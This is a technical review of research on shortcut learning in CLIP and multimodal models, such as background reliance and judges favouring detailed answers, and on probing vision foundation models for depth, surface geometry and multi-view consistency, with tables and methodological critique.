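A tester starts by guessing at a shortcut, for example that a model recognises waterbirds partly by the water. The tester then compares the model's accuracy on pictures where the suspected feature agrees with the right answer and on pictures where it points to a wrong one. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a test of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

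| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The group gap is 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. It is best to calculate it separately for each kind of bird, because CLIP does better on landbirds whatever the background. An ordinary test can hide the gap. Suppose half the test birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Overall accuracy is then

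$$\tfrac12(0.95\times88.3+0.05\times70.1)+\tfrac12(0.95\times99.1+0.05\times90.5)=93.0\%.$$

If the proportions are reversed, so that 95% of each kind appear on the other background, accuracy falls to 81.0%.

In natural photographs, a group gap alone does not prove that the background matters, since birds on land may also be farther away or half hidden by leaves. A more direct test is to edit only the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the model was using that feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes adding random noise to just the background region that networks associate with loggerhead turtles. CLIP's accuracy on the turtles fell from 84.6% to 30.8%, and that of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. Two other classifiers lost 35 and 31 points, less than CLIP's 54, so web-scale training did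 not make CLIP unusually robust. However, the percentages imply a set of only about 65 pictures, and noise can disturb a network wherever it appears, so a good control would add the same amount of noise to a region that should not affect the answer.

Editing images also helps to distinguish a shortcut from ignorance or poor perception. Suppose a model labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". Its success with polar bears on snow proves little, because it may be recognising the snow. A polar bear on plain grey is a better test. If the model labels that bear correctly, the grass misled it. If it fails, it either doesn't know the animal or can't make it out, and enlarging the bear will help only if the problem is perception.

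### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured how well one CLIP model recognised each animal on each background. For 45 animals, accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of these, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group, giving 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

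Across all 45 animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the hard group. The table lists five that were trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The last column gives the factor by which the hard backgrounds reduce the odds of a correct answer.

| Network | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
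| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

The drop in percentage points nearly halves, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. They report that this also holds for effective robustness. But the drop barely changes when measured in odds. The largest network makes half as many errors as the smallest on the hard backgrounds, which is a real gain for its users. It also makes half as many on the easy ones, so there is little sign that it has stopped using the background.

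Adding pictures helped less than enlarging the network. Going from LAION's 400 million pictures to its two billion reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. When ViT-L/14 was trained on two collections filtered for quality, the drops were only 9.4 and 10.2 points. Here too, accuracy rose in both groups, and the hard backgrounds still divided the odds of a correct answer by 2.1 and 2.4.

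Wang and colleagues also give a reason to expect that captions won't remove the shortcut. In a simplified model with one stable feature and one background feature, they prove that contrastive training matches captions to the background if the two features are strongly correlated and the background takes up enough of the picture. They then fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, where most images of each kind had a background colour specific to that kind. Training with captions made the model no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

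### A test made from CLIP's own mistakes

One CLIP model's results determined which backgrounds counted as hard, so that model was bound to do worse on them. The hard backgrounds divide its odds of a correct answer by 3.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 for the other CLIP models. Part of its 30-point drop is therefore probably due to the selection, and the figure shouldn't be taken as typical of CLIP. But the weaknesses are widely shared across models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 image models and found an average correlation of 0.69 between models in their gaps for individual classes.

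The selection also favours ImageNet models, which Wang and colleagues found more robust than CLIP on these photographs. The advantage varies between models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 got 75.0% on the hard group, while an OpenAI CLIP model with about the same accuracy on the easy group got 70.3%. But ResNet-50 scored almost the same as the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 in each group.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether the gap has much to do with backgrounds. They divided each picture into regions, blocked CLIP from using each region in turn, and recorded how far its score for the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP's ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven.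 Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, and account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method can miss a shortcut, however. If the cat's shape leaves a model undecided between jaguar and cheetah, the scenery may decide the answer even though the cat is still the region that matters most. Changing the scenery would reveal this. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and had an image editor place each object in 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for three. The editor may have damaged some of the objects, so part of the drop may not be due to the scenery.

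*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports the opposite edit, isolating the animal from its background. After this edit, the CounterAnimal gaps for two strong CLIP models remained at around 10 and 6 points. Something other than the background, perhaps pose or distance, must make the hard photographs harder, which could also explain why the odds in the table hardly change with size.

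The edited pictures give a cleaner test of scale. Three CLIP networks of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, classified 59.7%, 60.2% and 61.6% of the pictures correctly in the new settings. Multiplying their error rates by the share of errors driven by the background gives 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8% of all pictures, so background-driven errors were about as common in the largest network as in the smallest. When Agarwal and colleagues also made the objects smaller, the background-driven share of the largest network's errors rose from 17.8% to 32.7%. Relying more on the background is sensible when an object is hard to see, because a blurred shape in a pasture probably is a cow. Better perception can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut. Among models trained on the same filtered pictures, the background drove 30.5% of errors on small objects in one that divides the image into finer patches,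 compared with 50.7% in one that uses coarser patches.

Other evidence favours scale more clearly. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the object, and found that larger models were better at telling these from pictures that do contain the object. CLIP also handled such cues better than linear classifiers did. It did worse with ambiguous names such as "crane", which is a language problem rather than a shortcut, and with writing in the picture.

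### Umbrellas in the sun

Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text and can answer questions about a whole scene. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for shortcuts among 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading feature could explain, such as calling a sunny scene rainy because somebody holds an umbrella. For each of the resulting 194 cases, the team generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature.

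Some cases pass that filter by chance. A model that gets 70% of pictures right with or without the feature will still show a difference of three pictures or more in the expected direction about 11% of the time. If the three models err independently, a case with no real effect has about a 30% chance of passing. About 30 of the 124 cases could have passed by chance, so most are probably real.

On the original pictures, 15 models got between 15% and 38% right, while guessing would give about 41%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they got 64% to 85%. Scores below guessing suggest that something draws the models towards a particular wrong answer. But the original pictures were collected from GPT-4o's errors, so any model that makes similar errors would also score low on them. The generated pictures are a fairer test. On those, OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, which reason at length before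 answering, scored highest, with 51.5% and 50.0%. GPT-4o got 47.0%, so reasoning helped a little. Size did not help reliably. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters beat the 11-billion version on ordinary questions, but on pictures with the misleading feature it got 38.1% and the smaller model got 42.6%.

Yang and colleagues found that warning GPT-4o about misleading features helped it more than asking it to reason step by step. The warning raised its score from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated ones, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 25.0% and 48.4%. The pictures were the same each time, so poor perception cannot explain all the errors, though 41.9% is still only about as good as guessing. The team also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on some of the shortcuts. This raised its score on others from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its score on ordinary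 questions by about 14 points, so the features that mislead a model in these cases seem to help it elsewhere.

All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, and adds a group of pictures that show an object's usual scenery without the object. If a model identifies a cow in a picture of an empty pasture, the animal's shape cannot be the reason. The paper reports that retraining reduced such errors on several benchmarks, including MM-SpuBench, which tests multimodal models for shortcuts. So at least one small model from 2026 still made such errors before retraining.

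### Judging without the picture

Developers increasingly use multimodal models to grade other models' answers. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave models acting as judges a question, a picture and two answers, and compared their choices with human preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it.

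The suspected shortcut is a preference for the more detailed answer. In one example, a question about a park's name, the correct answer is that the picture doesn't show it, but the judge prefers an answer that invents a name. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points higher when people preferred the more detailed answer than when they preferred the less detailed one. They preferred the less detailed answer in 32% of cases, so the figures imply accuracies of about 85% and 26%. On a balanced set, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

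Detailed answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long. GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it. Judges often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, yet still chose the wrong answer when judging. That suggests a shortcut rather than poor perception, although the evidence is a set of examples, not a measured rate. Zou and colleagues also instructed the judges to value depth and detail as well as accuracy, so some of the bias may come from following those instructions too closely.

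A more capable model does not necessarily have a smaller gap. The gap was 60.2 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B, an older open model, and almost the same for GPT-4o, but 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Words that give the answer away

Language models can take shortcuts in text-only tasks. In one standard task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this doesn't show that a model uses the word to decide. They similarly point out that SpurLens, a 2025 method by Hosseini and colleagues, measures a gap between groups of pictures rather than the effect of a cue, because it compares accuracy on pictures where the cue happens to be present or absent.

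*UNMASK* automates both steps. A language model proposes patterns and writes a small program to detect each one. A statistical test discards patterns that don't predict a label, and another check looks for examples where a pattern seems to mislead the classifier. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. For BERT, an early language model, nine of ten patterns passed this last test. For RoBERTa, a successor pretrained on more text, six did, and none of the signs of contradiction that misled BERT affected it. Supporters of scaling would expect this, but two small models from 2018 and 2019 cannot establish a trend. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, the method found no pattern that they used, so a correlation in the data does not always become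 a shortcut.

A language model can also use grammar as a shortcut. If questions with a certain grammatical form are nearly always about geography, the model may treat that form as a sign of the subject. Shaib and colleagues studied this problem in 2025. Researchers can test for it by changing a question's words so that the right answer changes but the form doesn't, and then by rephrasing the question in a different form with the same meaning.

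### Newer models on easy questions

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 235 questions collected from students, who were asked in October 2025 for ones that seemed easy for people but that the leading models got wrong. Models that scored higher on general capability also did better on these questions. GPT-5 scored 37.8% on the questions with a picture, and GPT-5.5, released about eight months later, scored 58.7%. Some of this gain comes from the choice of questions. The students picked ones that the older models had failed, and a new model will make somewhat different errors, so it would score higher on them even if it were no more capable.

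The result favours supporters of scaling but has little to do with shortcuts. Only 8 of the 235 questions are about irrelevant or misleading context, while most of the others test skills such as counting, spatial reasoning and spelling. One of the eight describes a dark room and a drawer of red, white and green socks, mentions that the light comes on, and asks how many socks one must take out to be sure of a pair. The answer is two, rather than the four of the well-known puzzle, because one can now see the socks. GPT-5.5 received seven of the eight questions and answered them all correctly in each of four attempts. That is encouraging, but a model that fails one such question in ten would have almost an even chance of getting all seven right. Larger models did not always do better. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored about 8 points lower on the seven questions than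 the smallest version, a difference of about two answers in 28.

Some of the other questions may also involve shortcuts. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that models often report a familiar pattern instead of what the picture shows, citing *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). A model that sees a dog with five legs and answers "four" might be relying on what it knows about dogs, or it might count badly. Distinguishing the two would require a matching picture of an ordinary dog and pictures of unfamiliar objects with four and five parts. GPT-5.5 got only 25% on the benchmark's six questions about recognising attributes and patterns, but we don't know why without such controls.

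### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A test can only reveal shortcuts that somebody, or some program, has thought of. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations without a list of suspects. They rank a set of pictures by how well a model matches them to a word, have another model write captions for all of them, and compare how often each item $e$ appears among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole set:

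$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

A vision model called AIMv2 ranked smiling faces too high for the word "good". For "person", the share of pictures showing Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among its top-ranked pictures than in the whole set.

The captions contain errors, but these need not reverse the result. If the captioning model mentions an item with probability $\alpha$ when it is present and $\beta$ when it is absent, the measured difference is $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7. This assumes the captioning model is equally reliable on top-ranked pictures and the rest, which may not hold if the clearest pictures are also the easiest to match.

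Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. The exception was smiling in a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. Smiles were underrepresented among the top pictures by 8.7 points in the first collection and overrepresented by 2.0 points in the second. The researchers tested several models but did not set out to measure the effect of scale. A skewed ranking isn't necessarily an error, since there is no right answer to which face is the best example of a person. Testing whether the smile itself affects the ranking would require editing the smile and leaving the rest of the face unchanged.

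## Probing vision models for depth, geometry and physical scene factors

The shortcut tests evaluated models' answers, but the encoding claim is about what a model represents internally. A model might identify a cow from the grass behind it while its features still encode a good estimate of the cow's distance. Researchers look for such estimates by training probes on frozen features. In vision models, they have focused on depth, surface orientation, material, light and support (what rests on what), because these factors produce the image and a person could change them, for example by moving a chair or dimming a lamp.

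None of them can be read off a single pixel. For a matt surface, a pixel's brightness is roughly

$$I=\rho\,L\cos\theta,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the material reflects, $L$ is the strength of the light and $\theta$ is the angle at which the surface is turned away from it. A white wall with $\rho=0.8$ has a brightness of 40 under a lamp of strength 50 that faces it directly. A grey wall with $\rho=0.4$ has the same brightness under a lamp of strength 100, and so does the white wall under that stronger lamp if it is turned 60 degrees away. Distance is just as ambiguous, since an object twice as large and twice as far away looks the same. A network whose features contain these quantities must have used the rest of the scene to separate them, which is a good part of what causal representation learning sets out to do.

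Unlike the other factors, depth depends on the camera's position, so it is a cause of the image but not a property of the room.

### What a probe's score depends on

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the features $f(x)$ of a picture, or of one patch of it, and predicts

$$\hat y=w\cdot f(x)+b,$$

where the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known answers. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) gives the usual interpretation: the lower the probe's error, the more the features encode the property. Whether that is right depends on how the researcher sets up the study.

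The labels may come from a depth camera, from people who outline objects by hand, or from another model, and any errors in them affect the probe's score. Different properties can be easiest to read at different layers, so a probe on the last layer alone may miss something that an earlier layer holds. Trying all forty layers of a large network also gives forty chances of a lucky score, so the researcher should choose the layer using one set of images and report the result on another.

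The size of the probe also affects how its results can be interpreted. A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the network's features. A larger probe could compute depth itself from the edges and textures that any reasonable features preserve, so its success would not show that the network had already computed depth. But a linear probe could miss depth that the network does represent, since the network may well store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

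Controls help to show how much of a probe's score comes from pretraining. Probing an untrained network of the same design shows what the architecture and the probe achieve without pretraining, and probing raw pixels shows what the probe can read directly from the image. Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe scores when there is nothing to learn. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applied this last control to 14 frozen vision networks, ten of them taken from multimodal language models, and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels. A network passed if its real score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. Even if none of the 14 networks encoded the property being probed, at least one would pass on a given task about half the time ($1-0.95^{14}=51\%$, if the results were independent). The paper therefore calls its threshold descriptive. It also warns that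 a score near the shuffled level doesn't prove the information is missing, because these probes used features averaged over the image.

A control with scrambled labels does not show whether a probe has learned the wrong cue. For example, if a camera stands 1.5 metres above a level floor, a point on the floor $d$ metres away appears below the horizon at a slope of $1.5/d$, which is 0.75 at two metres and 0.375 at four. Vision networks encode each patch's position in the image, so a probe could convert height in the image into depth without recognising anything. The same rule would give half the true distance if the camera were raised to three metres. A researcher can check for this by training a probe on positions alone or by moving the camera.

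### Two regions at a time

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reduced each property to a yes-or-no question about two regions of a photograph, such as whether region A is farther away than region B. They averaged the vision model's features over each region to get two vectors, $v_A$ and $v_B$, and trained a linear classifier on the difference between them. For each property, they used pairs from only 400 pictures for training, another 100 pictures to choose the vision model's best layer, and up to 1,000 more for testing.

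The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for four of the five models tested. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier scores a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50. DINOv2 is a model from Meta that learns from pictures without labels or captions, largely by giving similar features to different crops of the same picture. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text by removing noise step by step, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and VQGAN is an older image generator trained on ImageNet.

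| Question about the two regions | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Is B the shadow of A? | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 94.5 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Does B support A? | 92.8 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they parts of one object that something in front divides? | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
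| Are they made of the same material? | 83.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 82.1 | 86.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

The depth classifier outputs "yes" when $w\cdot(v_A-v_B)+b$ is positive, which, apart from the constant $b$, means that $w\cdot v_A$ is larger than $w\cdot v_B$. So there is a single direction in DINOv2's features along which farther regions nearly always score higher. The identifiability theorems led us to expect something like this, since they show that hidden variables can be recovered up to a linear transformation. DINOv2 was trained without any depth labels.

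For shadow, material, occlusion and the two questions about planes, Zhan and colleagues used the absolute difference $|v_A-v_B|$, because the order of the regions doesn't matter. A classifier trained on this difference measures how alike two regions are, not a value for either one. The score of 95.8 for shadows is therefore weaker evidence about light than it appears. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, so a rule that pairs every object with the nearest shadow would probably score well without using the position of the light source.

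Zhan and colleagues compared their scores with chance but not with an untrained network or a rule based on position. VQGAN, the weakest of the models, is a rough substitute for these baselines. It still reaches 91.8 on depth order and 89.0 on shadows, so much of the high scores on those tasks may reflect easy questions. The perpendicular-plane task separates the models better, with OpenCLIP 14 points behind Stable Diffusion. Knowing what the objects are helps less on this task, because the same table top is perpendicular to a wall but not to the top of a stool. No model did very well on material or occlusion, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the networks lack this information or encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

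### Depth at every pixel

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) set a much harder test in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. Their probe had to predict the depth and surface direction at every pixel. They saw no reason to expect a network to encode geometry linearly or in a single layer, so their probe was a small non-linear network that took input from several layers at once.

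For rooms, they counted a pixel as correct if the predicted and true depth differed by a factor of less than 1.25. For single objects, where absolute distance is nearly impossible to judge, they rescaled depth to run from the nearest to the farthest point on the object. A surface direction counted as correct here if it was within 11.25 degrees of the true direction. These are the percentages of correct pixels for the smaller DINOv2 and CLIP models and for Stable Diffusion.

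| | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in rooms | 93.4 | 82.6 | 52.1 |
| Depth on objects | 68.8 | 51.9 | 25.0 |
| Surface direction in rooms | 62.0 | 58.3 | 28.9 |
| Surface direction on objects | 47.6 | 40.3 | 17.0 |

The probe recovered details such as a cow's ear and the outline of a desk chair from DINOv2's features. From CLIP's features, it produced blurred maps that seemed to follow rough rules like "floor pixels are close". Such rules fail on objects because people photograph them from all sides, and CLIP's predictions for objects were clearly wrong.

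CLIP had scored 99.2 on depth order, almost as high as DINOv2, but the two results are compatible. Zhan and colleagues kept a pair of regions only if one was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and they averaged over whole regions, so the classifier had to order two clearly different distances. Suppose a chair is 2 metres away and a cupboard 4 metres, and a probe estimates 2.6 and 3.1. It has the order right. But it is out by a factor of 1.3 for the chair and 1.29 for the cupboard, so every pixel of both counts as wrong in the harder test. A rule that floors are close and cupboards stand against walls can order most pairs in a room. El Banani and colleagues preferred dense tasks partly because knowledge of what things are gives less help there. (The OpenCLIP model in the earlier study was also much larger, though going from the small CLIP model to a larger one changed its room score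 only from 52.1% to 51.7%.)

El Banani and colleagues also examined why CLIP does badly. Training data doesn't explain it, because a CLIP model trained on LAION, the dataset Stable Diffusion learned from, still scored only 52.5% on room depth. SigLIP, which learns from captions with a different loss, reached 63.8%. The network's design made the largest difference. A convolutional CLIP model trained on LAION scored 78.1%, and 82.1% with more varied alterations of its training images. But convolution doesn't always help, since among models trained to classify ImageNet images, the convolutional one did worse. They concluded that no single factor explains CLIP's poor performance.

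Comparing CLIP with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, is more relevant to the dispute about scale. DINO learned from ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's collection of 400 million pictures, and scored 80.4% on room depth. Training on a lot of data doesn't make the features encode depth if the objective and the network don't require it. When the method stays the same, more data and larger networks can help. iBOT's score rose from 83.9% to 91.1% when both its network and its ImageNet training set grew, although either change alone added only about one point.

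DINOv2 even beat MiDaS, which was trained on measured depth and scored 78.7% on rooms with a larger network than the smaller DINOv2's. The result is less surprising because El Banani and colleagues replaced MiDaS's depth decoder, the part that turns features into depth, with a new probe. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) describes the same practice in a protocol for testing V-JEPA 2.1, a recent version of a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. The tester removes any depth decoder a model came with, freezes the encoder and trains an identical probe on measured room depths. This compares the models' features fairly but does not rank complete depth estimators.

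DINOv2's developers collected its 142 million training pictures partly by searching for ones similar to those in several test datasets, including NYUv2, the source of the rooms in this test. As with CLIP and sketches, the test pictures were more familiar to the model than they seem. DINOv2 also led on the single objects, which came from another dataset, and this suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain its success.

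### The same object from the other side

An object doesn't change when the viewer moves, so El Banani and colleagues expected good features to identify the same point on it from two viewpoints. They tested this without training a probe. For each point in one image, they found the point in the other with the most similar features. They then kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and checked them against the object's known shape.

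| Change in viewpoint | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| 30–60° | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| 60–90° | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| 90–120° | 32.0% | 11.1% |

Some decline is natural because distant viewpoints share less visible surface. But at the same angle DINOv2 found almost three times as many correct matches as Stable Diffusion, so the difficulty of the pictures is not the only cause. Stable Diffusion's mistakes on chairs followed a pattern of matching one leg to another, apparently because its features encode something like "the chair leg on the right of the picture", and which leg is on the right changes as the camera moves. El Banani and colleagues suspected that the same weakness caused the two-faced animals in 3D models that other researchers had built with image generators.

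The test requires features to stay the same while the camera moves, which is more than the encoding claim requires. Depth has to change when the camera moves, and a network could represent a chair differently from each side, but systematically enough for a trained probe to decode. Still, a variable that represents a chair's leg should track that leg across views, and in this test it often failed to do so.

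Newer features match parts better, but part matching can be a misleading sign of 3D understanding. The task is to find, for example, the left ear of one dog given the left ear of another. *Semantic Correspondence* (2025) reports that DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, placed 58.4% of keypoints correctly without further training, ahead of DINOv2. El Banani and colleagues had found that success at this task correlates more with success on single-image tasks than with matching across viewpoints, since photographers tend to show animals from the same side. *DINOv3* (2025) does report tests of 3D matching, along with linear probes for depth, so these measurements have become routine for new vision models. *Splat and Distill* (February 2026) still describes vision foundation models as limited in depth, surface direction and matching. It improved DINOv2 by adding a 3D scene reconstruction network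 to the training.

*DINOcular* (2026) reports a clear gain from training on several views of the same scene, especially when the viewpoint changes a lot. On pairs of room photographs, the small DINOcular model beat a mid-sized DINOv3. Two views of one room are a natural intervention because the camera moves while the furniture stays in place. According to the theory of content and style, such pairs are valuable because they show a network which quantities can change while the others stay fixed.

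### Learning from a moving camera

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on video learn geometry from it. A shallow transformer probe received the models' frozen features for four frames and had to predict the depth of each pixel, the movement of the camera, and the position of every visible point in the first frame's coordinate system.

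A probe of this size could do much of the geometry itself, so Huang and colleagues added two comparisons. The first was DINOv2 processing each frame separately, which left the probe to relate the frames to one another. The second was Fast3R, a model trained on 3D data to predict the same kind of point positions. Fast3R's training data included CO3Dv2, which contains videos of single objects, but not DL3DV, which contains large, cluttered scenes. The researchers rescaled every scene, so the errors have no unit, and they multiplied the point errors by ten.

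| Frozen features | Objects: points | Objects: depth | Scenes: points | Scenes: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frame by frame | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

WAN2.1-14B, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, came close to Fast3R on objects and clearly beat it on scenes. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can learn geometry from a predictive objective without being given any. DINOv2 had lower depth errors than V-JEPA in both columns, but its point error on scenes was nearly twice V-JEPA's. Estimating depth in each frame is a different task from locating everything in one shared space, and the models that processed the frames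 together had an advantage in the second task.

The reference geometry came from another model, VGGT, which received all the frames of each video instead of four. Huang and colleagues consider its output much more accurate than the datasets' own annotations, and they are probably right. But the table measures agreement with VGGT, so a correct prediction counts as an error wherever VGGT is wrong. Checking a sample of scenes with a laser scanner would show whether the ranking of the models depends on using VGGT as the reference.

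Model size had no consistent effect. WAN's point error was 23% lower with 14 billion parameters than with 1.3 billion, but its developers had also added high-quality video at the same time. CogVideoX did 2% worse with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Extra training on geometry also had mixed results. Aether, a version of CogVideoX given this training, did better than the original on scenes and slightly worse on objects, perhaps because its extra data were mostly large synthetic scenes from games and simulators.

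In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues trained VGGT's design from scratch on the two datasets, once in its usual form, which fine-tunes DINO features, and once with frozen WAN features. The point error on scenes fell from 2.751 with DINO to 1.034 with WAN. So when 3D data are scarce, frozen features learned from video work better than fine-tuned features learned from still images. The result might be different with the far larger datasets used to train the original VGGT.

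### Cameras outside the training range

All these studies tested their probes on scenes much like the ones used to fit them, so they would not have detected a probe that had learned a rule about camera height. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) reports a stricter test. It fitted probes to predict viewing direction, then compared their errors for directions within the range used for fitting, near it and outside it. It also fitted a baseline that received geometric measurements but no features from any vision model. The table gives the errors for DINOv2, the image generator PixArt-α and the non-linear version of that baseline.

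| Objects | Features | Within | Near | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | DINOv2 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| | PixArt-α | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| | Geometry only | 2.4 | 10.1 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | DINOv2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 54.6 |
| | PixArt-α | 3.0 | 19.5 | 67.8 |
| | Geometry only | 2.6 | 13.1 | 86.5 |
| Pairs of cubes | DINOv2 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 69.5 |
| | PixArt-α | 3.5 | 11.1 | 34.3 |
| | Geometry only | 3.6 | 14.0 | 67.6 |

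Within the familiar range, a probe that uses a few measurements and no vision model does about as well as one that uses pretrained features, so good results there don't show that DINOv2 has learned anything beyond what those measurements supply. Outside the range, the pretrained features do much better than the baseline on spheres. The error is below 7 with DINOv2 and 8.0 with CLIP, while the baseline's rises above 60. But DINOv2 does about the same as the baseline on pairs of cubes, and not much better on cylinders.

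A failure outside the range may come from the probe rather than the features. A probe trained on a narrow set of directions may fit one of many formulas that agree on those directions but disagree elsewhere, even though the features would support a better one. A few examples from outside the range would show whether the probe or the features caused the failure. Without such examples, someone who wants to rely on the features under new conditions has the same practical problem in either case.

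In *Less Decoder is More Encoder*, Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to do three tasks by imitation, using frozen features as the robots' only view of the scene. They then shifted the camera, as a bump might. Policies built on DINOv3 failed once the shift exceeded 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Policies built on VGGT, a model trained on 3D data, kept working at much larger shifts, as did those built on SNAP, the model the paper proposes. SNAP takes DINOv3's frozen features from several views and learns to predict the features of a view it has not received. Its training requires camera positions but no measured depth.

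### Better prediction, worse features

Kaashyap and colleagues also varied how SNAP divides its work between an encoder, which combines the views it receives, and a decoder, which predicts the missing view from the encoder's output. The result bears directly on whether a model that predicts well also learns good variables. In the strictest version, the decoder had to predict each patch of the missing view without using information from neighbouring patches. Looser versions let patches exchange information within progressively larger blocks, up to the whole view.

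As the restriction loosened, the model predicted the missing view better, but its encoder's frozen features became less useful for matching points, locating the camera and estimating its movement. Kaashyap and colleagues explain that a powerful decoder can fill in a plausible view using general patterns learned from images, so the encoder needs to supply less information about where things are. Supporters of scaling usually judge a pretrained model by its loss, but in this case lower loss went with features that were less useful for geometric tasks.

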